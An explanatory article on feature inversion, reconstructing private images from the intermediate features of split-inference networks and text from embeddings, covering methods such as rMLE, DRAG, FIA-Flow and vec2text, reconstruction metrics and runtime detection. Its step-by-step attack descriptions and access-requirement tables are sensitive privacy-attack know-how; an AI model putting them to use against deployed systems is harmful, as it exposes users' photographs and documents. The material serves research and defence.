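# Online Detection of Feature Inversion in Deployed Neural Networks

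## What are feature inversion and online detection?

Feature inversion means reconstructing a neural network's input, such as a photograph, prompt or document, from the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Someone who obtains those numbers, such as the operator of a server that receives them from a phone, can often recover something close to the original. Online detection is recognising such an attempt while the network is in use, early enough to respond.

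### Layers, features and embeddings

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, writes the output of layer number l as

h(l) = f( W(l) · h(l−1) + b(l) )

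where h(l−1) is the output of the layer before, W(l) is the weight matrix, b(l) is the list of offsets (the biases) and f is the nonlinear function. A common choice for f keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases. Afterwards they normally stay fixed, and running the finished network on a new input is called inference.

The numbers in h(l) are the layer's activations. In many image networks, the activations of the early layers form a grid that keeps the picture's layout, while the last layers hold a short list of scores, one for each kind of object. Activations at an inner layer are called intermediate features when someone sends, stores or otherwise exposes them.

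An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a network outputs to represent a whole text or image. Developers train embedding networks so that similar texts get nearby vectors, which lets a search engine match a question to a document that shares none of its words.

### Why features travel

One reason is that small devices cannot run large networks. As He, Zhang and Lee (2019) explain in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, a phone or camera has little computing power, storage and battery, but sending every raw input to the cloud uses a lot of bandwidth and gives the cloud's operator private data. Split inference is a compromise in which the device runs the first layers of a trained model and sends the intermediate features to a server, which runs the rest. *Position Matters* (2026) describes this split for a vision transformer, a common type of image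 network built from L similar blocks. The device runs blocks 1 to k, and the server runs the remaining L − k blocks and returns the prediction.

Features can take up more bandwidth than the video they came from, depending on where engineers split the network, so the video industry is writing a standard for compressing them. MPEG, the standards group behind much of digital video, has issued a committee draft called Feature Coding for Machines, designed so that existing video chips can do the compression. The committee's ballot started on May 9, 2026, according to the ISO/IEC (2026) project record. A finished standard would make it easier for devices and servers from different makers to exchange features.

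Text features, by contrast, are mostly sent elsewhere for search. A company that wants to search its own documents runs each one through an embedding network and keeps the vectors in a vector database, which is built to find the vectors nearest to a given one. An outside provider often hosts that database, so the provider holds a vector for every document or passage, even if the documents themselves stay with the company.

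In split inference, the server never receives the picture, and *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos et al., 2026) cites several papers that treat this as protection for the user. Feature inversion is an attack on that protection. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He et al., 2025) names two potential attackers, an outsider who intercepts the features in transit and a curious cloud server that analyses them beyond what its task requires. Such a server can be a passive attacker, which follows the protocol and analyses only the data it normally receives. An active attacker sends extra queries or departs from the protocol to obtain more data.

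### A worked example

Take an input of two numbers, x = (3, 1), and a single layer with no offset and no nonlinear function. The weight matrix W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The layer computes

- first feature: 2 · 3 + 1 · 1 = 7
- second feature: 1 · 3 + 1 · 1 = 4

An attacker who has the features (7, 4) and knows W can recover x by multiplying the features by the inverse of W, which has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). This gives 7 − 4 = 3 and −7 + 2 · 4 = 1, which are the exact entries of x.

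If this attacker didn't know W but could send test inputs to the layer, two queries would be enough to recover it. The input (1, 0) returns (2, 1), the first column of W, and the input (0, 1) returns (1, 1), the second column. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the network's structure and weights, and black-box when the attacker has only inputs and outputs to work from.

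Now suppose that the layer outputs only one feature, the sum x1 + x2 = 4. The input (3, 1) fits, but so do (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 0) and infinitely many others, and the attacker can't tell which is right from the feature alone. The attacker also needs a prior, which is knowledge of what inputs are plausible. If the only inputs with this sum that ever occur are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and (3, 1) occurs nine times in ten, the attacker can guess (3, 1) and usually be right. If the two are equally common, an attacker who wants the smallest average squared error will guess (2, 2), halfway between them, even though that input never occurs.

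Real networks usually behave more like the one-feature layer than the two-feature one. They discard information, especially in deeper layers, so several different images can produce nearly the same features. Perera and colleagues conclude that a reconstruction method has to generate any detail the features don't determine. A reconstruction can therefore be sharp and convincing but wrong in places, which matters when judging how much private information a leak has exposed.

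### From research instrument to attack

Inversion of modern image networks did not start as an attack. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know what image networks retain about a picture, and they found out by trying to get the picture back. Their method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step so as to minimise

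‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λ R(x)

Φ(x) is the features of the candidate image x, and Φ₀ is the features to be inverted. The first term measures how much Φ(x) differs from Φ₀. R(x) is the prior, a penalty on images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too abruptly. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Mahendran and Vedaldi applied this method to every layer of a then well-known image classifier, using 100 test photographs. The images reconstructed from the convolutional layers, which come first in the network, were all photographically faithful, though fuzzier at deeper layers. The final layer has only 1,000 numbers, and reconstructing a picture of a flamingo from them produced several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes. When the researchers lowered λ considerably, the features still matched very well but the images barely resembled natural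 ones. This is the x1 + x2 = 4 problem with hundreds of thousands of unknowns. Many images fit the features, and the reconstructions look natural largely because of the prior.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) instead trained a second network on pairs of images and features to predict the image from the features. This inverse network learns its prior from the training images, so no one has to write a formula for R. Training takes a long time, but afterwards each reconstruction takes one pass of about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with roughly 6 seconds for the step-by-step search.

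Their network was trained for squared error, so it returns the average of all the natural images that could have produced the features. This is the (2, 2) answer again, and in a photograph it appears as blur. The blurry images still showed colours and rough outlines, even when the only input was the classifier's final list of class probabilities. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search gave sharper pictures but lost colour and position in the higher layers. How much a layer appears to reveal therefore depends partly on the inversion method, and a poor reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are safe.

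The same two methods became attacks once devices began sending features to servers. He et al. (2019) present their work as the first to investigate the privacy of inference inputs when a network is split between a device and a server. They assume that the device is trustworthy and that the server follows the protocol but tries to recover the input. If the server knows the device's layers, the attack minimises almost the same expression as Mahendran and Vedaldi's. If it can only query those layers, the attack trains an inverse network. If it can do neither, it first builds a substitute for the layers and then inverts the substitute. The experiments established that the risk exists, but they used small networks on handwritten digits and thumbnail-sized photographs, so they give limited evidence of how large the risk is for a modern system. Later attacks have used generative image models to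 supply the missing detail, and a parallel line of work recovers text from embeddings.

The technique also has legitimate uses. Perera and colleagues want an operator to be able to see the scene that triggered a camera's alert when only the features are available. They describe inversion as "an attack or a service", depending on who uses it.

### How it differs from neighbouring attacks

Several attacks on machine-learning systems have similar names and recover different things.

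| Attack | What the attacker works from | What the attacker learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature inversion | The intermediate features or embedding of one input | That input |
| Model inversion | A trained model, often only through queries | Representative examples of its training data |
| Gradient inversion | Gradients shared during training | The training examples that produced them |
| Membership inference | A trained model and a candidate record | Whether the record was in the training set |
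| Model extraction | Answers to many queries | A working copy of the model |

Feature inversion and model inversion recover different things, as in attacks on a face-recognition service. In model inversion, the attacker picks a person whom the model can recognise and searches for a face that the model assigns to that person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes the result as a class representative, an image similar in content to the training images but not a direct copy of any of them. In feature inversion, the attacker wants the photograph that a particular user submitted this morning. The model's weights contain no trace of that photograph because training ended before the user took it, so the attacker has to obtain the features computed from it.

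Gradient inversion is an attack on the training process. A gradient is the list of weight changes that would most quickly reduce the model's error on some examples. In several shared training schemes, participants send each other gradients to avoid sending data. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), defines gradient inversion by its use of the training gradient.

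The two-number layer shows how gradients can leak an input. Suppose the error changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in the first feature. The gradient for the first row of W is 0.5 · (3, 1) = (1.5, 0.5), and the gradient for that feature's offset is 0.5. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives (3, 1), the private input. Averaging over many examples makes recovery harder. Split inference sends no gradients. In split learning, a client and server train a divided model together, sending features in one direction and gradients in the other, which can expose a participant to both kinds of inversion.

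Authors do not use these names consistently. He et al. put "model inversion" in their title, but their attack recovers inference inputs from intermediate features, which makes it feature inversion. Yang et al. use "model inversion" for attacks on gradients, outputs and intermediate representations. A defence against "model inversion" may therefore have been tested on any of these attacks, and the only way to tell which is to check what the attacker in the experiments had access to.

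### Detection while the service runs

A detector is online if it produces its result while the service is running, soon enough for someone to refuse a query, suspend an account or stop sending features. An audit of last month's logs can show that an attack took place, but only after the attacker has obtained the photographs.

Most detectors give each event a score and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a service receives four queries from an attacker and six from ordinary users. The detector gives the attacker's queries scores of 10, 9, 8 and 5, and the ordinary users' queries scores of 7, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

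With the threshold at 8, the detector flags three of the four attack queries and none of the others. Its true positive rate, the share of attacks flagged, is 75%, and its false positive rate, the share of benign activity flagged, is zero. Lowering the threshold to 5 catches the fourth attack query but also flags two innocent users, so the true positive rate rises to 100% and the false positive rate to 33%. A busy service needs a far lower false positive rate, because at a million benign queries a day, even 1% means 10,000 false alarms.

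To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack query scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the example, the attack query scores higher in 22 of the 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, so the AUC is 22/24, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the very low false positive rates that a real service could tolerate.

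Attack success rate is the share of targets that the attacker reconstructs or classifies correctly. If each of the four attack queries targeted a different person's face and would have succeeded, blocking three of them cuts the success rate from 100% to 25%. Real attacks rarely depend on one query per target, so the success rate may not track the detection rate closely. An attack that needs thousands of queries may fail even if the detector misses half of them, but if a single leaked set of features is enough, an attacker may still succeed against a detector that catches 99% of queries.

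Most runtime detectors target attacks related to feature inversion. An early example, *PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023), is designed to detect model inversion and membership inference. It monitors queries to a deployed model and flags those that closely resemble earlier ones, because both attacks send long runs of similar queries. Its AUC against model inversion ranged from 0.69 to 0.92. Applying these figures to feature inversion would require further evidence, because a passive server can invert the features it already receives without sending the device any unusual queries.

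## How are images reconstructed from intermediate features?

An attacker who has the features of a photograph can reconstruct it in the two ways introduced above, by searching for an image with matching features or by running the features through an inverse network. A search usually needs the weights of the device's layers and takes minutes per image. An inverse network has to be trained on example pairs of images and features, but then takes seconds or less. Both methods have improved a lot since 2023, largely because attackers can now build on generative models that produce realistic photographs.

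### Searching for the image

Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, write the search as

x′ = the x that minimises d( f(x), h* ) + λ R(x)

Here f is the part of the network on the device, h* is the captured features, and d is any distance between two sets of features. The penalty R and its weight λ are the same as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's expression, which is a special case. The loop is simple:

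1. Start from a blank or random image.
2. Run it through the device's layers and measure the distance to h*.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the total.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the total.
5. Repeat, usually thousands of times.

The loop can be applied to the two-number layer from the worked example above, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The captured features are (7, 4) and the true input is (3, 1). Starting from (0, 0), with no penalty and a step size of 0.1, the squared distance is 7² + 4² = 65 and the gradient is (−36, −22). The first step moves the guess to (3.6, 2.2), where the squared distance is 9. The second moves it to (2.28, 1.36), where the squared distance is about 1.3. The squared distance has fallen by 98%, but the guess is still well off, and it takes about 100 steps to come within 0.04 of the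 true input. Progress is slow because raising one entry of the guess while lowering the other barely changes the features, so the gradient is small in that direction. A deep network has many such directions.

The 2019 white-box attack by He and colleagues, which later papers call rMLE (regularised maximum likelihood estimation), uses this loop with a total variation penalty. This penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth images. *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference* (2021) lists the attacker's inputs as the device's layers, the captured features, a number of iterations, a penalty weight and a step size. The attacker doesn't need training images. Lei and colleagues ran the attack for 20,000 iterations, which took about seven minutes per image.

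The attacker needs the weights for step 3. With them, the whole loop runs on the attacker's own computer. Ren and colleagues argue that such searches are easy to detect because they produce excessive queries, but that can only be true if the attacker lacks the weights and has to send each candidate image to someone else's copy of the network.

### Measuring a reconstruction

Papers in this field use three main scores to compare a reconstruction with the original image. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares them pixel by pixel, and each extra 10 decibels (dB) means a tenfold smaller mean squared error. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and equals 1 for identical images. MS-SSIM does the same at several scales. LPIPS measures the distance between the two images' features in a separate pretrained network, so a lower score means the images are more similar.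 It agrees better with human judgement than PSNR or SSIM.

How reconstruction methods compare depends heavily on the score used. Using features from ConvNeXt, a convolutional image classifier, Perera and colleagues measured nearly the same PSNR for a plain inverse network (20.9) and their own generative attack (20.8). On LPIPS, where lower is better, the plain network scored 0.65 and the generative attack 0.17. The plain network returns a blurred average, which barely lowers PSNR but makes LPIPS much worse.

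### Searching inside a generator

Total variation is a weak prior, since many smooth images look nothing like photographs. One improvement is to adjust something that generates the image instead of adjusting its pixels directly. A 2021 attack called LM (likelihood maximisation) feeds fixed random noise into a convolutional network and adjusts the network's weights until the features of its output image match the target features. Convolutional networks produce natural textures more readily than they produce noise, so their structure acts as a prior.

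GLASS, a 2023 attack by Li and colleagues, uses the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic image. GLASS runs the usual loop but adjusts the latent code instead of the pixels, so nearly every candidate is a plausible face. However, the generator can't produce every face, and the closest one it can produce may belong to a different person.

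Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, loosen this restriction in stages. Their attack first samples many latent codes and optimises them to find a good starting point. It then splits the generator into blocks and optimises the output of each block before passing it to the next. Early blocks set the overall look of the face, and later ones set the details. Each stage can reach images that no latent code would have produced, so the attack limits the total change at each stage to keep the images from degrading.

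The main test used 64 × 64 pixel celebrity faces and ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier, with the network split at three depths. The progressive attack reached a PSNR of 33.1, 27.4 and 21.8 from the shallowest split to the deepest, compared with 29.3, 25.5 and 20.3 for GLASS and 24.1, 21.3 and 14.1 for rMLE. At the deepest split, removing the staged optimisation lowered the progressive attack's PSNR from 21.8 to 18.2. Keeping the stages but removing the limit on changes lowered it to 18.7, so the stages and the limit seem to work only in combination.

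Those conditions were favourable because the GAN had been trained on other faces from the same collection. The score at the deepest split fell to 18.9 with a GAN trained on a different face collection. The score was 21.6 at the shallowest split and 16.0 at the deepest for 224 × 224 images and the much larger ResNet-152, again with a mismatched GAN.

Qiu and colleagues also tested a version for attackers without the weights. Instead of using the gradient, it tries many candidates and moves towards the better ones, querying the device's layers for each candidate. It is the only variant described here that has to keep querying during the attack. It works much worse than the gradient version, which makes no queries, with PSNR at the shallowest split dropping from 33.1 to 19.3.

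### Guided diffusion

GANs work best on a narrow subject such as faces, while diffusion models can handle almost any subject. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images, and can then start from pure noise and denoise it step by step into a photograph. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

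*Unlocking Visual Secrets* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the diffusion model like a GAN, adjusting the starting noise over 1,500 iterations to produce an image with the right features. It also adds two techniques that matter for real systems. An attacker who can guess something about the scene can steer the model with a prompt such as "blue sky". If the device sends features from video, the attacker can also reconstruct neighbouring frames together. On ten clips, a term that kept four consecutive frames similar raised PSNR by an average of 7.3 dB. A camera that streams features may therefore leak more about each frame than tests on single photographs suggest.

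DRAG, which stands for data reconstruction attack using guided diffusion, intervenes at every denoising step. It goes as follows:

1. Start from a random latent.
2. Ask the diffusion model for its best guess at the finished, noise-free image.
3. Run that guess through the device's layers and measure the distance to the captured features.
4. Compute the gradient of the distance and take a denoising step that leans in the direction that reduces it.
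5. Add a little noise back and repeat steps 2 to 4, 16 times in all, before going on to the next noise level.

The guess in step 2 is necessary because the device's layers were trained on clean images, and their output on a partly denoised image would be unreliable. With 250 noise levels, the attack makes 4,000 guided steps, which took about 33 minutes per image.

Lei and colleagues attacked three widely used image encoders: CLIP-ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-Base, which are vision transformers with 12 blocks, and CLIP-RN50, which is a convolutional network. They took ten test images from each of three collections: everyday scenes (MSCOCO), faces (FFHQ) and ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Thirty images is a small sample, but the differences at depth are large. These are the LPIPS scores for CLIP-ViT-B/16, where lower is closer to the original:

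| Attack | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rMLE | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| LM | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| GLASS | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| DRAG | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

At shallow layers, LM beats DRAG because the features already determine the image and a strong prior adds little. By layer 12, the three older attacks have failed, but DRAG still returns a recognisable image. At the deepest split, DRAG's LPIPS was 0.14 on DINOv2-Base and 0.22 on CLIP-RN50, compared with 0.41 and 0.34 for the best older attack on each model.

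Much of that advantage depends on having a suitable prior. When Stable Diffusion was replaced with a model trained only on bedrooms, DRAG's LPIPS at layer 12 rose from 0.19 to 0.49. That was still the best score of the four methods, but at layer 9 DRAG with the bedroom model scored 0.39, clearly worse than LM's 0.21. A suitable prior is easy to get for ordinary photographs, because general-purpose diffusion models are free to download. It could be harder to get for medical scans or other images that are rare in those models' training data.

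### Training an inverse network

The second approach needs no gradient from the device's layers. The attacker trains an inverse network g to minimise the average of ‖g(f(x)) − x‖², as in Dosovitskiy and Brox's work and He and colleagues' black-box attack. Minimising this average makes the reconstructions blurry.

An inverse network can work with a small training set. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) examines devices that send only part of their features, such as the positions of the largest activations. On such features, an inverse network trained on as few as 100 images outperformed a white-box search, and it also worked on kinds of object missing from its training images. A hand-written distance and penalty poorly suit a bare list of positions, whereas a network can learn from examples which patterns match which images.

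*DIA* (diffusion-based inverse network attack), by Chen, Li and colleagues, uses a diffusion model as the inverse network to get rid of the blur. During training, noise is added to an image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and the features. A companion network feeds the features in again at every level, because attaching them only to the input left visible artefacts. To reconstruct an image, DIA starts from pure noise and denoises it over 1,000 steps, guided by the captured features, which takes less than a minute.

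DIA, trained on 40,000 images, clearly improved reconstruction, but only for 32 × 32 pixel images. Against a small convolutional network split after its fourth layer, it reached an SSIM of 0.94, compared with 0.69 for He and colleagues' inverse network. After the sixth layer the gain was much smaller, from 0.43 to 0.50. When DIA was trained on a different image collection, with overlapping categories removed, its scores fell only slightly, to 0.93 and 0.48.

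The black-box attack in *Unlocking Visual Secrets* needs far fewer pairs. It trains a small network on 4,096 pairs to turn features into the starting input of a frozen diffusion model, which then produces the picture. At layer 36 of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, the attack reached a PSNR of 23.9, compared with 29.9 for the paper's white-box search. Knowing the weights still helps, though much less than it did for the progressive GAN attack.

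### FIA-Flow

FIA-Flow (Ren et al., CVPR 2026) splits the job into two easier steps. In the first, called alignment, a network converts the features into the latent space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the compressed format that its decoder can turn into pixels. Training moves the converted features closer to the true image's latent and also compares the decoded pictures. The resulting picture has roughly the right layout but looks blurry, because the converted features differ slightly from the latents the decoder was trained on.

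The second job is to correct this with flow matching, a technique for moving points from one distribution to another. Call the aligned latent z_s and the true latent z_x. The straight path between them is

z_t = (1 − t) z_s + t z_x, for t from 0 to 1

and a point on it moves with constant velocity z_x − z_s. FIA-Flow trains a network v to predict that velocity. At attack time, when z_x is unknown, it takes a single step:

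estimated latent = z_s + v(z_s)

If z_s is 2 and z_x is 5, the network should predict 3, and one step lands on 5. But suppose two different photographs both give z_s = 2, and their true latents are 4 and 6. The best prediction under squared error is again 3, so the step lands on 5, halfway between the two true latents. Perera and colleagues point out that a single step with an ideal velocity network returns this average, and such averaging is a known cause of blurry images. FIA-Flow is also trained with an LPIPS penalty on the finished picture, and this penalty and the pretrained Stable Diffusion weights probably make its images sharp.

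Ren and colleagues trained on 4,096 ImageNet images and tested on 1,000 others. They targeted the classifiers AlexNet, ResNet-50 and Swin-B, the object detector YOLO11n and the general-purpose encoder DINOv2-B. Besides the usual scores, they used a vision-language model, GPT-4o mini, to describe each original and its reconstruction, and counted how often both descriptions named the same main object. The "older" columns give the best result among the existing methods they ran, all of them white-box.

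| Target and layer | LPIPS, older | LPIPS, FIA-Flow | Same object, older | Same object, FIA-Flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, features.10 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 10.6% | 16.6% |
| ResNet-50, layer1.2 (shallow) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, layer4.2 (deep) | 0.71 | 0.40 | 9.4% | 18.0% |
| Swin-B, features.3 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| YOLO11n, model.8 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 18.2% | 23.9% |
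| DINOv2-B, block 11 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 28.3% | 30.4% |

FIA-Flow beats the white-box attacks in every row, which is impressive for a black-box attack. But the comparison omits the strongest competing attacks, DRAG, DIA and that of Zhang and colleagues, which the paper lists among existing methods but doesn't run. On the last block of DINOv2, FIA-Flow's LPIPS of 0.41 is much worse than the 0.14 that Lei and colleagues report for DRAG. The two papers used different test images, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that half an hour of white-box search still recovers more than one black-box pass.

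ResNet-50 gave the correct label for 36.8% of the reconstructions from layer4.2, about double the 18.0% in which the vision-language model recognised the main object. But ResNet-50 was also the attacked network, so it may respond to traces of its own features that a person wouldn't notice. The 18.0% figure is therefore a better guide to what a human snoop would learn, though it is too low because the reconstructions used a single step for speed. With ten steps, it rose to 38.3%.

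Perera and colleagues' own attack, from November 2026, addresses the averaging. A first network predicts a range of latents that fit the features, and the attack draws one at random. The velocity network then receives the features at every step, whereas FIA-Flow's receives only the aligned latent. With 68,410 training pairs for every method, they measured LPIPS between 0.15 and 0.20 for their attack and between 0.18 and 0.22 for one-step FIA-Flow across five target networks, including ConvNeXt and DINOv3. Each run also gives a slightly different picture, so an attacker could compare several to see which details were determined by the features and which were added by the generator.

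### Why deeper layers are harder

Every layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so later layers can only lose information about the input. Pooling merges neighbouring positions, and the nonlinear function discards negative values by replacing them with zero. A classifier also doesn't need to preserve details that don't affect the label, such as the exact shape of a shadow in a picture of a lighthouse. This loss is visible in FIA-Flow's scores on ResNet-50, which drop sharply at the fourth stage. The vision-language model recognised the same object in 70.1%, 69.8% and 63.4% of reconstructions from the first three stages, but in only 18.0% from the fourth.

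A second problem with older attacks is that their gradient search gets stuck, which is easy to mistake for information missing from the features. At layer 12 of CLIP-ViT-B/16, rMLE reached an MS-SSIM of 0.39 and LM only 0.26, but a plain inverse network that Lei and colleagues trained on the same layer scored 0.74. The features therefore still contained the layout of the scene, and the gradient search had failed to find it. Lei and colleagues then used the inverse network's blurry output as DRAG's starting point, a variant they call DRAG++. The result kept most of that layout (MS-SSIM 0.73) and halved the LPIPS distance from 0.36 to 0.17.

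Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier method that avoids the same obstacle by inverting a deep network in shallow pieces. It needs no image data because it uses activation statistics that many networks store from training.

Absolute depth is a poor predictor of how well features resist inversion. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed images better from layer 24 of ResNet-50 than from layer 12 of ResNet-18, and found that the middle layers of the two networks leak about equally. The training task also matters. *Position Matters* compared two vision transformers with the same architecture. One was trained to classify images, and its features became harder to invert with depth. The other, MAE-B/16, was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and it leaked almost as much at the deepest split as at the shallowest. Zhang and colleagues likewise found CLIP easier to invert than classifiers at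 the same depth, and suggest that encoders meant for many tasks have to keep more information about the image.

Researchers disagree on whether transformers leak more than convolutional networks. Chen and colleagues found transformers much more vulnerable, with an SSIM above 0.95 after nine of twelve blocks, and cite their lack of downsampling as a reason. Zhang and colleagues found transformers harder to invert and suggest that they filter out fine detail. Image size may partly explain the disagreement. In Chen and colleagues' smaller transformer, each patch has 4 × 4 pixels in three colours, or 48 numbers, and the network represents it with 192, four times as many. In the ViT-B/16 that *Position Matters* tested, a patch and its representation both have 768 numbers, so the representation has no spare capacity. Results on tiny images may therefore overstate how much full-sized transformers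 leak.

New attacks recover much more from a network's deep layers than earlier ones did, but their results are still limited. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues' white-box search failed at layer 48 of ResNet-50, with a PSNR of 5.2, and a text prompt about the background raised it only to 14.9. FIA-Flow reaches 20.3 in the last stage of the same network, without the weights or a prompt. Most of its pictures from that stage still show the wrong object, or none that the vision-language model could match. Splitting a classifier near its end therefore gives some protection from casual snooping, but attackers can reconstruct a recognisable picture from even the last layer of a general-purpose encoder.

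### What each attack needs

Ren and colleagues compare how many training images existing attacks need, listing 1.28 million for AR (a white-box inverse network from 2022), 40,000 for DIA, 4,096 for Zhang and colleagues' black-box attack, and fewer than 4,096 for FIA-Flow. However, FIA-Flow's main experiments used exactly 4,096, the same number as Zhang and colleagues' attack. A test at ResNet-50's deep layer is stronger evidence that FIA-Flow needs little data. With only 128 training pairs, PSNR fell from 20.3 to 19.0 and the share of matching objects from 18.0% to 12.5%. None of these counts include the huge image collections used to train Stable Diffusion, which the attacker gets already trained.

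Attacks that need pairs have to query the device's layers unless the attacker has a copy of the weights, but the attacker can finish querying before the victim sends anything. The attacker can also collect the pairs from their own phone if it runs the same app. If the device uses a public encoder such as CLIP, the attacker can download the weights and send no queries. For this reason, Lei and colleagues consider white-box access an increasingly reasonable assumption. In the table, "queries" means inputs sent to the device's layers when the attacker has no copy of the weights.

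| Attack | Access needed | Input-feature pairs | Work per picture | When it sends queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rMLE | Weights | None | 20,000 steps, about 7 minutes | Never |
| Progressive GAN attack | Weights | None, but images to train the GAN | Up to 20,000 steps per stage | Never |
| Progressive GAN attack, black-box | Queries | None, but images to train the GAN | A gradient-free search | Throughout every attack |
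| DRAG | Weights | None | 4,000 steps, about 33 minutes | Never |
| AR | Weights | 1.28 million | One pass | Never |
| DIA | Queries | 40,000 | 1,000 steps, under a minute | Before the attack |
| Zhang and colleagues, black-box | Queries | 4,096 | One pass, then a diffusion model | Before the attack |
| FIA-Flow | Queries | 4,096, or as few as 128 with some loss | One step | Before the attack |
| Perera and colleagues | Queries | 68,410 | 20 evaluations of the velocity network | Before the attack |

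## How is text recovered from embeddings and hidden states?

Text enters a network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens in the language model Llama-3). The network uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers, its token vector, and all later layers compute from these vectors. Gradient search is harder for text than for images, because slightly changing a token vector usually produces a vector that belongs to no token, while a slightly altered pixel is still valid. But a fixed vocabulary helps the attacker check guesses, because a guessed token is either right or wrong, and running it through the network can show which.

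Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, whose vectors are the numbers 1, 4 and 10, and the network computes (v − 3)² from a token vector v. The private token is B, so the attacker captures (4 − 3)² = 1. A gradient search that starts at 0 and takes small steps will stop at v = 2, because (2 − 3)² is also 1. No token has the vector 2. The nearest is A, but the network's output for A is 4, so A is wrong. B gives 1, which matches the captured value exactly.

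Checking every possible text this way is hopeless, since 32 tokens from Llama-3's vocabulary can form about 10¹⁶³ different texts. An attacker needs a way to narrow down the candidates, and the options depend on which numbers have leaked. An embedding compresses the whole text into one vector. Hidden states are the intermediate features of a language model, and each layer produces one vector for every token, which gives the attacker much more to work with. (Guessing a prompt from the model's answers exploits a different leak.)

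### Text from a single embedding

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known attack on embeddings, vec2text, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. The attacker has one embedding and can send texts to the encoder, the network that produced it. The attack then runs in a loop:

1. Guess: a small language model, trained on pairs of texts and embeddings, reads the target embedding and writes a first version of the text.
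2. Embed: the attacker sends this version to the encoder and gets its embedding back.
3. Compare: the attacker subtracts one embedding from the other.
4. Correct: a second language model reads the current version, both embeddings and their difference, and writes a better version.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the embeddings match or the rounds run out.

One test sentence described Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first reconstruction had the right name and country but the wrong birthday and town. The second had the right year and profession, the third was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact. Over the four rounds, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the reconstruction and the original rose from 0.85 to 1.00. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same.

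On 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open encoder, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction raised the exact-match rate to 40.6%. Adding beam search, which keeps several candidates in each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to the target, raised it to 92.0%. The first guess made little difference to the final result. In a separate test, the exact-match rate was 50.0% when correction started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the trained guess.

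Longer texts are harder to recover because they have to fit into a vector of the same size. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, vec2text recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens exactly, but 8.0% of those of about 81 tokens. Exact match can understate the leak. The longer reconstructions still had a token F1 of 84 out of 100, which measures how many tokens two texts share, regardless of order. On clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

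Newer commercial encoders are also vulnerable. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal*, retrained vec2text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. These are the exact-match rates, ignoring capital letters:

| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
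| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The attack used at most five corrections and no beam search, so a patient attacker could probably achieve much higher rates. However, some of the 47.4% may come from predictable wording. Health questions often follow a template such as "What are the symptoms of", and Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how much a language model could guess without the embedding.

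### Fewer pairs or fewer queries

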